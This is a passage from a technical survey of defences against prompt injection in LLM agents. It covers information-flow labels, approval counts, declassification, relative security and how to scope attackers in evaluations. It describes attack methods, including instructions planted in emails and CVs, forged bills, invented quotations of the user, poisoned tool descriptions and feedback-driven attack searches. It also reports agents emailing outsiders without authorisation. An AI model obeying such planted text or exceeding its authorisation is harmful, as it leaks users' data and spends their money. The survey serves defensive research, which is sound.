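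Missing labels are easier to deal with. RTBAS treats any passage without a label as public and trusted, which is the most dangerous default. A system can instead assume that unlabelled passages are private and untrusted. Microsoft suggests labelling results as untrusted if the tool reaches the open web, and as private if it requires a login. Such defaults are safe where they err towards caution, but they mark more data than necessary and so make the second premise more burdensome.

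Labels based on location can be wrong as well. GitHub's MCP server labels issues in private repositories as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a private issue, any instruction in the complaint is labeled trusted too. A finer label could record the customer as the author, but only if the employee or the software preserves that information when copying.

The tests of FIDES avoided much of this difficulty. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the defence was given the attack locations in advance. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. Amounts and dates counted as trusted, and the agent changed the password because it judged a large amount suspicious. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger could in principle trigger the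 change with a large payment and no injected text.

The guarantee covers an attacker only if every component in W is labelled "untrusted". Kolluri and colleagues note that FIDES and CaMeL trust the user and the tools, and that direct injection and poisoned tool descriptions are out of scope. These defences therefore cover the stranger who writes to the mail assistant, but not the supplier or the malicious user. Labelling the tool descriptions as untrusted would extend the guarantee to the supplier. However, the assistant reads those descriptions at the start of every session, so it could then never take a consequential action without approval.

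### When everything becomes untrusted

The second premise rests on the cautious assumption that everything a model has read influences everything it writes. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls the result taint explosion. It can do harm even with no attacker present, as the ordinary agent's losses on Slack in the FIDES tests show.

One approach is to keep the model from reading what it doesn't need. FIDES does this by storing data in variables, and RTBAS does it by blanking out passages. In RTBAS, a mistake by the screener reduces usefulness more than safety. If it wrongly marks the stranger's mail as relevant, the next call counts as untrusted and needs confirmation. If it wrongly marks the mail as irrelevant, the model never sees it and can't follow the instructions in it.

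The screener still leaves a narrower gap. It reads the whole conversation, including the stranger's mail, but the joined label covers only the passages it selects. Suppose the owner says to pay the plumber unless a mail reports that the bill has already been settled. If something in the inbox leads the screener to select no mail, the model receives only the owner's words and may pay the bill a second time, in a context labelled as trusted. This is an implicit flow, because the inbox affects the payment by influencing which passages the model receives.

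Screening also reduced needless questions. In 37 tasks involving private data, always asking the user led to unnecessary confirmations in 11. RTBAS with the language-model screener asked unnecessarily in 3 and failed to ask in 4. In those 4, the software may have blanked out private data that the task needed, so the data didn't necessarily leak. On banking tasks, the two screeners roughly doubled the running time, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 and 9.7.

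Štorek and colleagues, who work at Columbia University, replace the all-or-nothing label with a measurement. Their method imagines small random shifts in a passage's embedding, the numbers that represent its words inside the model. It then estimates, in bits, how much the model's next output would reveal about the shift. Near the given prompt, they approximate the model as a linear function with added noise. In the simplest case, with a single input of variance τ, sensitivity a and noise of variance 1, the information is

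½ log₂(1 + τa²).

With τ = 1, a sensitivity of 0.1 gives about 0.007 bits and a sensitivity of 10 gives about 3.3 bits. A policy can then act only on strong influences.

In an example from Štorek and colleagues, an agent screens job applications, and one applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, which the agent follows. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. On three benchmarks with six open-weight models, it found nearly all the harmful flows. A small model judging only the passages the method picked out did at least as well as GPT-5.5 judging alone, at about an eightieth of the cost. Štorek and colleagues could also take the measurements on a small model and apply them to one up to 200 times larger, which helps because outsiders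 can't inspect the internals of most commercial models.

They used a computer to check a proof that the method doesn't underestimate influence, but the proof covers only small shifts around one fixed prompt. Noninterference concerns what would happen if the stranger had sent an entirely different mail. The method can miss influence when a model is almost certain of its next word, because a small shift then barely changes the probabilities, although a different mail might have produced a different word. The high detection rate suggests that this was rare in the tests, but an attacker could look for such cases. Any threshold also permits some influence, so the method gives up the strict guarantee in exchange for fewer false alarms.

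### Harm without an action

The false claim about the plumber is a problem for the third premise, because the assistant only displays a summary and there is no action to refuse. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this kind of attack judgment manipulation, in which content steers a model's reasoning without giving it an instruction. The paper proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. That would exclude irrelevant flattery in a job application, but not the claim about the plumber, which is false but relevant to a summary of the mail. Labels don't establish whether a claim is true, because they record only who may have written it, and even a trusted source can be wrong.

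The planted instruction that makes FIDES's quarantined model write an empty summary is prompt injection by any definition. It does harm if the owner misses an urgent message, yet no consequential action takes place. This case counts against the premise even if a defender excludes false facts from prompt injection because they contain no instruction.

Costa and colleagues allow for treating answers to the user as consequential where they matter, so that the policy covers them too. Applied strictly, such a policy would stop the assistant from showing any summary of a stranger's mail. A milder remedy is to display the label, so that the owner knows the summary rests on untrusted sources. But if the owner still believes the false claim and types "find me another plumber", the request counts as fully trusted, because labels can't track the stranger's influence through the owner's judgment. The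 third premise is therefore best read as a claim about the agent's own actions, and a guarantee built on it doesn't cover what people do after reading the agent's answers.

### How many actions still need approval

The conclusion of the argument is to refuse, but many agents ask a person instead. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes the usual comparison unfair. Published results compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that acts freely, whereas products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before most actions with effects. They propose two measures of autonomy:

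- the approval load, which is the total number of approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks;
- the completion rate at k, which is the share of all tasks completed with at most k approvals each.

For example, if an agent completes three of four tasks and needs zero, one and three approvals for them, its load is 4. Its completion rate is 25% at k = 0, 50% at k = 1 and 75% at k = 3.

They compared four agents on AgentDojo. The ordinary agent needed approval for every consequential action, and the others only for calls that failed a policy check. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

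| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The first two rows most directly show how many consequential actions can proceed unattended. Adding labels to the same agent removed about a third of the approvals without reducing task completion. FIDES removed about 61%, but it also plans its tasks differently, so this figure covers a different set of actions.

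Prudentia, a new agent by Kolluri and colleagues, builds on FIDES. It tells the model the labels and policies so that the model can look for a plan that satisfies them, and it requires the model to justify opening a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving each action based on it. For an email containing ten errands, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but that one decision carries more risk.

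With the model o4-mini, Prudentia had a load of 19.2 and FIDES had a load of 36.8. The load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%), but adjusting for this only reduces its advantage from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.85.

On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. The user tasks in WASP only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted content to decide what to do.

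Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in AgentDojo runs without attacks, and assumed that a person would reject any harmful action. That assumption is generous. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Fewer and more informative requests might therefore improve security as well as save time.

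Flowsh applies the same policies to an agent's command line, where it is hard to predict what a command will do. It tracks which files and websites a command uses and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished, and blocks any web request that violates the policy before it leaves the computer. The user then sees the effect that needs approval, such as sending a confidential document to an unknown server, instead of guessing it from the command.

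Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox, which restricts files and websites by fixed lists and had the highest completion rate of the alternatives. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on 17 office-style tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. The differences in approvals are large partly because each system had to request approval for every action it couldn't show to be safe, and the sandbox can guarantee little. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 attacks succeeded against Flowsh, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

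## Influence that the task permits

Integrity defences block untrusted influence on consequential actions or ask the owner to approve it, but some tasks require that influence. If the owner tells the mail assistant to pay the bill in the plumber's email, the amount has to come from the email. If the assistant also arranges meetings, it has to tell strangers when the owner is free.

Both tasks violate noninterference. Paying a bill violates the integrity requirement, T(a, s) = T(a′, s), because a bill for €180 and a bill for €240 lead to different payments. Replying to a meeting request violates the confidentiality requirement, O(a, s) = O(a, s′), because the reply depends on the owner's calendar. The problem predates agents, and Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic note in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that many systems release sensitive information as part of their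 intended function.

There are three main ways to permit such influence without permitting all influence. The owner can list exceptions, a defence can check who had the authority to request an action, or a tester can compare the agent with a hypothetical version that ignores injected instructions.

### Listed exceptions

Declassification is an exception to a secrecy rule, and endorsement is an exception to an integrity rule. For the two tasks, the owner could let the assistant declassify free times and endorse the amount on the bill.

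An attacker may be able to influence how the agent uses an exception. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (2004), Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic therefore ask that attackers be unable to exploit declassification to release more than intended. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) puts the condition informally: an attacker who interferes must not learn more than one who only watches. In the notation used here, if one attacker input doesn't reveal the difference between two secrets, no other input may reveal it:

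if O(a, s) = O(a, s′), then O(a′, s) = O(a′, s′), for all a, a′, s and s′.

The program p := u × s violates this condition when p is public, u is untrusted and s is secret. An attacker learns s by setting u to 1 but learns nothing by setting it to 0. For a deterministic system, a tester can demonstrate a violation with four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacker inputs.

The calendar assistant violates the condition too. A stranger who sends a newsletter gets no reply, while one who sends a meeting request learns when the owner is free, so the stranger's text determines whether the assistant reveals the free times. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol points out that robust declassification rejects such an assistant unless the program endorses its test for whether an email is a meeting request. Myers and colleagues extended their condition to allow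 for endorsement. The owner could also avoid the problem by publishing the free times on a web page, because strangers' emails would not affect what the page reveals.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) added a limit on endorsement, called transparent endorsement. A program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Without this limit, a bidder in a sealed-bid auction might submit "Alice's bid plus one euro" without seeing Alice's bid. Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification, and the paper presents a small programming language that provably enforces both.

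The plumber wrote the €180 amount and can read it, so endorsing it is transparent. Suppose a stranger's bill instead gives the amount due as "the full balance of your account", and the assistant looks up the balance and fills in €6,412. The stranger couldn't have read that number, so the rule forbids endorsing it. This blocks a payment that would empty the account and reveal how much was in it. But the rule allows a false bill for €1,800, because the stranger can read that amount.

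Someone also has to write the exceptions for each task, and can easily make them too broad. For example, an exception for "the calendar" releases appointment titles as well as free times. Dongol also says that a release policy describes what the agent may disclose, not how much a prompt injection adds.

### Authority in context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that security depends on who requested an action and for what purpose, while many defences check only the action's content. For example, an instruction to delete file 13 is routine if the owner types it but an attack if a stranger planted it in a document.

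To support this, one author examined all 45 injection tasks in two benchmarks, 27 in AgentDojo and 18 in WASP, and found at least one situation for each task in which an ordinary user might request the same action. For example, a user might send passport and bank details to an outside address because they have hired an agency to apply for a visa, or make an outsider the owner of a software project because that person is the new technical lead.

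If these scenarios are realistic, no filter that sees only the action can block all 45 attacks without sometimes refusing a legitimate user. An action's content may still help distinguish attacks from legitimate requests. A single author judged which scenarios were plausible, and nobody estimated how often users make such requests. One attack splits a $30,000 transfer into payments of less than $10,000, which the author explains as a way to stay under daily transfer limits. That is possible, but unusual enough that an agent could reasonably ask the user first. The finding is a stronger objection to content filters than to the benchmarks' scores, because the benchmarks' designers know which instructions they planted.

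*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, by largely the same authors, defines security through four properties that must hold at every step. Checking them requires five oracles, which are imaginary functions that always give the right answer:

| Property | Question | Oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Is the agent pursuing an objective that the user requested and that it may pursue? | H_p extracts the objective from the request; H_Tr judges whether the run so far serves it |
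| Action alignment | Does this action serve the objective? | H_a |
| Source authorization | Did the instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source? | I finds the inputs that acted as instructions; L finds their sources |
| Data isolation | May data from these sources go to this destination? | L, together with a list of permitted flows |

The framework lets untrusted text influence an action that serves the user's task. If the user asks the agent to follow a recipe from a website, the agent may obey the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. Paying the plumber's bill would be acceptable for the same reason.

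However, the formula that combines the properties makes source authorization redundant. It requires H_a = 1 for every action, and it counts source authorization as satisfied if the source is authenticated or H_a = 1. The source check therefore never changes the verdict. This contradicts one of the paper's examples, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment method to use. The paper calls this a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. But it also states that the purchase serves the user's task, so the formula accepts the purchase if the data flows are permitted.

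A bill similarly specifies both an amount and an account to pay. The owner who says "pay the bill" probably means to let the email set the amount, and perhaps the account, but not which of the owner's own accounts the money comes from. An oracle that checks only whether the payment serves the task misses this distinction. It would need a record of which details the owner left to the email, such as a list of endorsements. For the calendar assistant, data isolation likewise requires a permitted flow from the calendar to the stranger, so the owner still has to list an exception.

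The oracles specify what information a defence would need, and nobody has built them. The paper calls finding the inputs that acted as instructions an open problem, and it doesn't claim that the four properties are sufficient. It cites AgentDojo results as evidence that approximating H_a works best. In those results, a tool filter reduced attack success by 88% and an injection detector by 86%, while marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request reduced it by at most 28%. The detector result is doubtful evidence, because the detector scans text for injections, much like the filters that Siu and colleagues criticise. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

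### Claims that the agent cannot check

Even a defence that asks the right questions about authority may get false answers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, analyse this problem using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It judges a flow of information by whether it follows the norms of its setting, and describes each norm by five parameters. For the calendar assistant, these could be:

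- sender: the assistant, on the owner's behalf;
- receiver: a stranger;
- subject: the owner;
- information type: free times;
- transmission principle, the condition under which the flow is acceptable: the stranger has asked for a meeting.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions in general. An attacker can supply a false value for a parameter, such as a claim that the department head has approved a refund, or persuade the agent that an action is legitimate by describing the harm of doing nothing. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore true ones.

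They prove a simple version of this trade-off. Suppose a genuine bill and a forged one look identical to the assistant after every check it can make, and let p be the probability that it pays a bill that looks like this. Then

P(pays the forged bill) + P(refuses the genuine bill) = p + (1 − p) = 1,

so at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more. An assistant that pays 90% of such bills pays 90% of the forgeries and refuses 10% of the genuine ones. The bound that Fei and colleagues proved for forged records in summaries gives the same result when the forgery is a perfect imitation.

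Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such pairs exist in every deployment. If the assistant compares the account number on a bill with the one on the plumber's earlier bills, a forgery with a different number no longer looks the same. The claim in their title therefore rests on a less formal argument, that attackers can invent endless contexts while each check covers only some of them. This argument is most convincing for an agent that never consults anyone, since an assistant that asks the owner about new payees doesn't have to choose between paying and refusing. The theorem also doesn't account for the size of each error, which the owner could limit by capping unattended payments at €200.

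Their experiments mostly show models misjudging context rather than being unable to check it. In one test, an attacker model wrote emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker had the assistant's system prompt, received feedback after each attempt, and could make up to 45 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails written without this feedback. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user. Labels would expose that trick, because the quotation would get the same label as the rest of the stranger's email.

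In another test, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant was already authorised to reply or merely invited a reply. Two injection filters were about as good as guessing at telling the two versions apart (AUROC of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). When the user had asked only for something like a summary, Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. A version of the model trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim therefore made little difference. Some of these replies may have been reasonable, because the users hadn't forbidden them and the system prompt told the assistant to act on its own when appropriate.

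A third test suggests that listed rules are still useful. In each of 100 email threads, a colleague asked for one action the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one the user hadn't, emailing an outside contact. GPT-5.2 emailed the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. All three models now have successors, so the exact rates matter less than how much one explicit sentence reduced them.

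### Relative security

Dongol proposes a definition of security for an agent that plans from the owner's request before reading anything untrusted, and then carries out the plan under a runtime monitor. The definition compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. This definition needs neither a list of exceptions nor a judgment about authority.

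Write O_ref for what the attacker sees of the reference agent. Then relative security requires, for any two secrets s and s′:

if O(a, s) ≠ O(a, s′) for some a, then O_ref(b, s) ≠ O_ref(b, s′) for some b.

Dongol states the full definition in terms of runs. For a run r, let Sec(r) be its secrets, Act(r) the attacker's inputs, and Obs(r) what the attacker sees. Two runs leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

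Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

Whenever two runs of the agent leak (σ₁, σ₂), two runs of the reference agent must leak the same pair. Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches, but the attacker's input may be different. Four examples show the effect:

| Example | Injected instruction | What the attacker learns from the agent | What the reference agent can reveal | Verdict |
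|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky Summariser | Open the attacker's web address with the account number attached | Account number | Nothing | Leaks |
| Fenced Summariser | The same | Nothing | Nothing | Secure |
| Meeting Reply | Send the calendar | Calendar | Calendar | Secure |
| Reset Code | Also include the reset code | Reset code | Calendar only | Leaks |

In Leaky Summariser, the plan is to look up the owner's account number, read an email and show a summary. If the account number ends in 4417 in one run and 9052 in another, the injected instruction makes the agent open a different address in each, and the attacker can tell the runs apart. The reference agent never opens an address, whatever the email contains, so the injection causes this leak. Fenced Summariser has the same plan, but the monitor blocks the tool for opening web pages as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still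 attempt the call, but it fails and the attacker sees nothing.

In Meeting Reply, the owner lets the calendar assistant send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger who writes only "send your calendar" hasn't requested one, so the agent breaks the owner's rule by obeying. The agent is still relatively secure, because the stranger could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. In Reset Code, the agent also holds a private code that it never sends as part of the task. No email can make the reference agent reveal the code, so revealing it in response to an injection is a leak.

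The verdict on Meeting Reply is reasonable if the owner doesn't mind who sees the calendar. It is less reasonable if the owner relies on the request to learn a stranger's name and purpose before sharing anything.

Relative security accepts Dongol's Meeting Reply case and rejects his Tagged Branch case. Explicit secrecy, the weaker guarantee that FIDES provides for secrets, does the reverse. It rejects Meeting Reply because the agent copies the calendar into a message, and it accepts Tagged Branch, in which an injection makes the plan send a 1 or a 0 depending on a secret.

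The definition also lets the owner check what the plan reveals without considering injections. Suppose the reference agent gives the same replies for any two calendars with the same free times, whatever a stranger sends. Dongol proves that a relatively secure agent then also reveals nothing about the calendar beyond the free times.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that withdraws certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol's fence theorem states that the agent is relatively secure if the fence withdraws every tool an injection can call and nothing restores them. This holds for every plan, and for an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent. The two runs differ only in the injected calls. The monitor refuses those calls without the attacker noticing, so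 the reference agent can wait while the agent attempts them.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call rather than a whole program.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The run ends. For a loop that never ends, the model must not go on obeying injections forever.
- Trusted code carries out the plan, and every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor first.
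- The attacker can't see refusals, the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
- A new session erases everything the model has retained from untrusted text.
- The attacker can't write to the sources of trusted inputs. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify.

The assumption about the schedule allows secrets to affect the arguments of an injected call but not its timing. This is a substantial restriction, because a real model reads both secrets and refusals, and either could affect whether it follows the injected instruction.

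If the plan itself has to close the fence, it must do so before the first untrusted read. Dongol's Middle Fence closes the fence after the agent reads an email but before the agent reads a secret. An injected call made after the email is read and before the fence closes can still send whatever was in the agent's memory at the start.

A fence around the mail tool would stop the calendar assistant from answering anyone. Relative security doesn't detect this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't answer either. A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure for the same reason, so testers have to measure task completion separately. The calendar assistant has to send mail after reading a stranger's request, so this theorem doesn't protect it from injections that use the same tool. Dongol's separate proof for Meeting Reply covers only one injection, "send your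 calendar".

### Twenty-five small agents

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and six are secure only under further conditions, such as the attacker not seeing refusals. For eight of the ten secure agents, the result covers only the attacks in the example, but the fence theorem and its version for endless loops extend two of these results to other attacks. Claude models helped write the results, and Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all of them.

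Two of the cases show why the order of steps matters. In Budget Race, the monitor allows one outgoing message per run. The model obeys the injection before the plan sends its reply, so the attacker receives the reset code and the monitor then refuses the owner's reply. In Budget First, the plan sends its message before reading any email, so no allowance is left for an injected message.

Marking untrusted text to indicate that the model should not follow it provides no guarantee under this definition. The definition allows for the worst possible model, which could follow marked text as readily as unmarked text. Marking may still reduce attacks on actual models.

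Dongol also modelled some reported attacks. A fence around the tool for creating pull requests would have stopped the GitHub attack, but it would also have blocked a genuine pull request to fix the issue. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, each new session reloaded the planted instruction, so a fence works only if the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

Tools that are safe separately can leak data when combined. Leaky Summariser is secure if it can only read the inbox, because it receives the planted instruction but cannot send anything out. It is also secure if it can only open web pages, because it never receives the instruction. With both tools, it leaks the account number.

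Removing a tool can also make an agent insecure by this definition. Suppose the plan calls for emailing a secret to the attacker, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure, because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the owner removes the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, and the web request becomes a leak even though the attacker learns no more than before. A tester therefore has to assess the tools as a set and reassess them after any change, including a removal.

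### What relative security leaves out

Relative security covers only leaks. If a stranger's email makes the assistant pay a false bill or delete the plumber's messages, but the attacker learns no secret, this doesn't violate the definition. Preventing these actions requires an integrity rule, such as a limit on what the assistant may endorse or a check on the payee.

The definition also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text. An ordinary agent loop has no such plan, because the model chooses each tool call as it goes. Dongol's model excludes tools whose replies depend on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The attacker could read private data in the query and choose the reply based on it.

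Relative security can also accept a much larger disclosure than any single run of the reference agent would make. In Dongol's example, an agent tells the attacker whether one guess at a secret is correct, until an injection makes it send the whole secret. Similarly, suppose a calendar assistant answers only whether its owner is free at the one time named in an email, and the week has 40 half-hour slots. Each normal reply reveals at most one bit, but an injection that makes the assistant send the whole week can reveal 40. Relative security accepts this disclosure because any two different weeks differ in at least one slot, and the reference agent would reveal that difference if asked about that slot.

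A stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects it. This version lets the reference agent's input depend on what the attacker sent to the real agent, but not on the secrets being compared. If two weeks differ only in one slot, the injected message can distinguish them, but a single question about a different slot can't. Dongol's proofs of the fence theorem and Meeting Reply both establish this stricter version.

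## Writing a scope into an evaluation

Noninterference and relative security give a verdict only after a tester has fixed what the attacker controls and sees. A written specification can do this in eight fields, each of which prevents a particular error:

| Field | What the tester writes down | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Every part that holds or carries information | Overlooking a channel, such as a log |
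| Write set | What the attacker may alter, and by which edits | Letting a stranger delete the plumber's mail |
| Read set | What the attacker sees, and when | Counting a theft whose proceeds the attacker never sees |
| Prior knowledge | What the attacker knows before the first attempt | Crediting a defence for the attacker's ignorance of it |
| Goal | The event that counts as success | Comparing a leak with an unearned refund |
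| Attempts | How many, with what feedback | Comparing one try with a hundred |
| Trusted parts | What the attacker can't touch, and its settings | Judging a defence that ran without its policy |
| Permitted influences | Which source may decide what | Treating the plumber's price as an attack |

The time of observation matters because an attacker can't use a log to improve a message sent before the log arrived. The read set also has to cover attackers who write nothing. The observer in *PolicySniff* (2026) runs programs on the same graphics processor as an agent's model and uses how they run to infer which policy the agent is following. Checking the agent's tool calls wouldn't prevent this, because the attack works even if the agent makes none.

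The settings of trusted parts matter because a defence's name doesn't identify what the testers ran. *MetaPI* (2026) tested CaMeL with a policy that allows every tool call, so its only protection came from planning before reading untrusted data. On one benchmark, *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran Progent without its policy updates. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to what the user's request needs. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted both defences to an agent that types shell commands and found no measurable gain in security, but limits that conclusion to its own adaptations. Settings can also change a commercial product's results. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them.

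*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for permitted influences. In each of its 90 test cases, the user's request determines which source settles the decision under attack. In one case, an agent resolves a dispute over a damaged item, and the platform's order record sets the refund at $899.99. The buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99, and this claim is an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a false reason would be misinformation but not an injection.

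### Three attackers of the mail assistant

Suppose the mail assistant's runtime monitor lets it send mail only to addresses in the owner's address book, which includes the plumber but none of the attackers. The attackers are a stranger who sends mail, a supplier who writes the tool descriptions, and someone who reads the assistant's logs. Unlike the earlier supplier, this one doesn't handle the mail.

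Some fields are the same for all three. The components are the usual six, with outgoing mail split into mail to the attacker and all other mail. The log holds copies of the owner's requests and the outgoing mail, so it is a way of reading existing components and doesn't need to be a seventh. The trusted parts are the model, the monitor, the tools' code, the system prompt and the test code. Incoming mail may determine the time of an appointment but not who receives a message, and tool descriptions may determine the format of a call but not its contents. The goal is to learn the owner's account number. The other fields differ:

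| | Stranger | Tool supplier | Log reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| May alter | Inbox, by adding messages of up to 2,000 characters | Tool descriptions, before a session starts | Nothing |
| May read | Tool descriptions; mail to the stranger, on arrival | Tool descriptions; mail to the supplier, on arrival | Tool descriptions; the owner's requests and all outgoing mail, after each session |
| Knows beforehand | How the assistant and monitor work, but not the next request | The same | The same |
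| Attempts | 20 messages | 20 versions of the descriptions | 20 sessions |

No two of these scopes are comparable, because only the stranger can add mail, only the supplier can change the descriptions, and only the log reader sees the requests. The log reader makes no attempts in the usual sense, so the tester instead counts the sessions that the log reader observes.

The timing of the supplier's edits also affects which defences apply. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that instructions in a tool's description reach the model before any tool runs. A fence that closes when the assistant opens its first email would therefore close too late.

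### Searching for the smallest successful scopes

Testing every combination of the 12 permissions would take 4,096 tests. The tester can first drop implausible combinations, such as those that include typing the owner's requests or directly opening the memory notes, which none of the three attackers can do. If any two of the attackers might collude, but not all three, seven plausible scopes remain: three pairs, three single attackers, and an attacker with only the access that all three share.

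The tester then starts with the largest plausible scopes, which are the pairs. Here are some invented results:

| Scope tested | Attack found? | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger and supplier | No | |
| Stranger and log reader | Yes | A planted message makes the assistant put the number in a reply to the plumber, and the log reader finds it there |
| Supplier and log reader | Yes | A false description says every mail must include the sender's account number |
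| Log reader alone | No | |

The stranger and the supplier don't need to be tested separately because they failed together. The log reader needs a separate test because both pairs that include the log reader succeeded, and the assistant might reveal the number in its ordinary work. If the log reader fails alone, the smallest successful scopes are those two pairs.

For a best possible attacker, these two scopes determine the answer for all the others. With the goal, the attempts and every other field except access held fixed, a scope is successful if the best attacker who has it reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold, such as 1%. As shown earlier, more access never lowers the best attacker's chances, so every scope that contains a successful one is also successful. Conversely, every successful scope contains a smallest successful one, because there are finitely many scopes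 and we can only move to a smaller successful scope within it so many times before none is left. A scope is therefore successful exactly when it contains a smallest successful scope.

If every combination of permissions is plausible, finding one smallest scope takes at most 12 further tests after an attack succeeds with full access. The tester removes each permission in turn and restores it only if the attack then fails. There may be other smallest scopes, so the tester also has to test the largest scopes that contain none of those already found. The example has two such scopes: the stranger with the supplier, and the log reader alone. The attack failed with both, so the list of smallest scopes is complete.

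Real tests only approximate this, because they measure the attacks someone found and not the best possible ones. A clear success still means that every larger scope counts as successful, but a failure is much less conclusive. The stranger and the supplier may have failed only because the tester wrote poor messages. If a better message later worked for the stranger alone, the stranger's scope would replace the combined scope of the stranger and log reader as a smallest successful scope, and the stranger and supplier together would also count as successful.

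Many failed attempts don't remove this doubt. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge to extract a secret from a mail assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, in which about 6,000 attempts failed. He considers this encouraging but no guarantee. Even 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and a much lower average rate wouldn't rule out a very effective message that nobody had tried.

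### Equal access, unequal attackers

Two attackers with the same scope can differ greatly in skill. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used one search method with two attacker models to write injections that work across many tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, GPT-5's injections succeeded 45.2% of the time and GPT-5-mini's 10.7%. A method that could also use the target's weights succeeded 24.1% of the time, so its greater access didn't make up for a weaker search than GPT-5's.

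Comparisons between human and automated attackers vary just as much. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, found successful injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In a 2025 study described below, people did better, succeeding in every selected scenario while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A specification should therefore name the people or program that wrote the attacks.

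The scope should also state how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The lower measured rates suggest that some scenarios are much harder than others, so a tester can't calculate the result for a hundred attempts from the result for one.

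Extra attempts don't always help this much. In AI4I's (2026) tests of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, most successful jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden content, needed only one or two rounds of rewriting. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) improved injections over several rounds against an agent protected by PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences. The success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Telling the attacker why each attempt had failed lowered the six-round rate to 23.4%, because the attacker then wrote text that passed the filter but was less persuasive to the agent. Here too, the measured rate fell although the attacker had more access.

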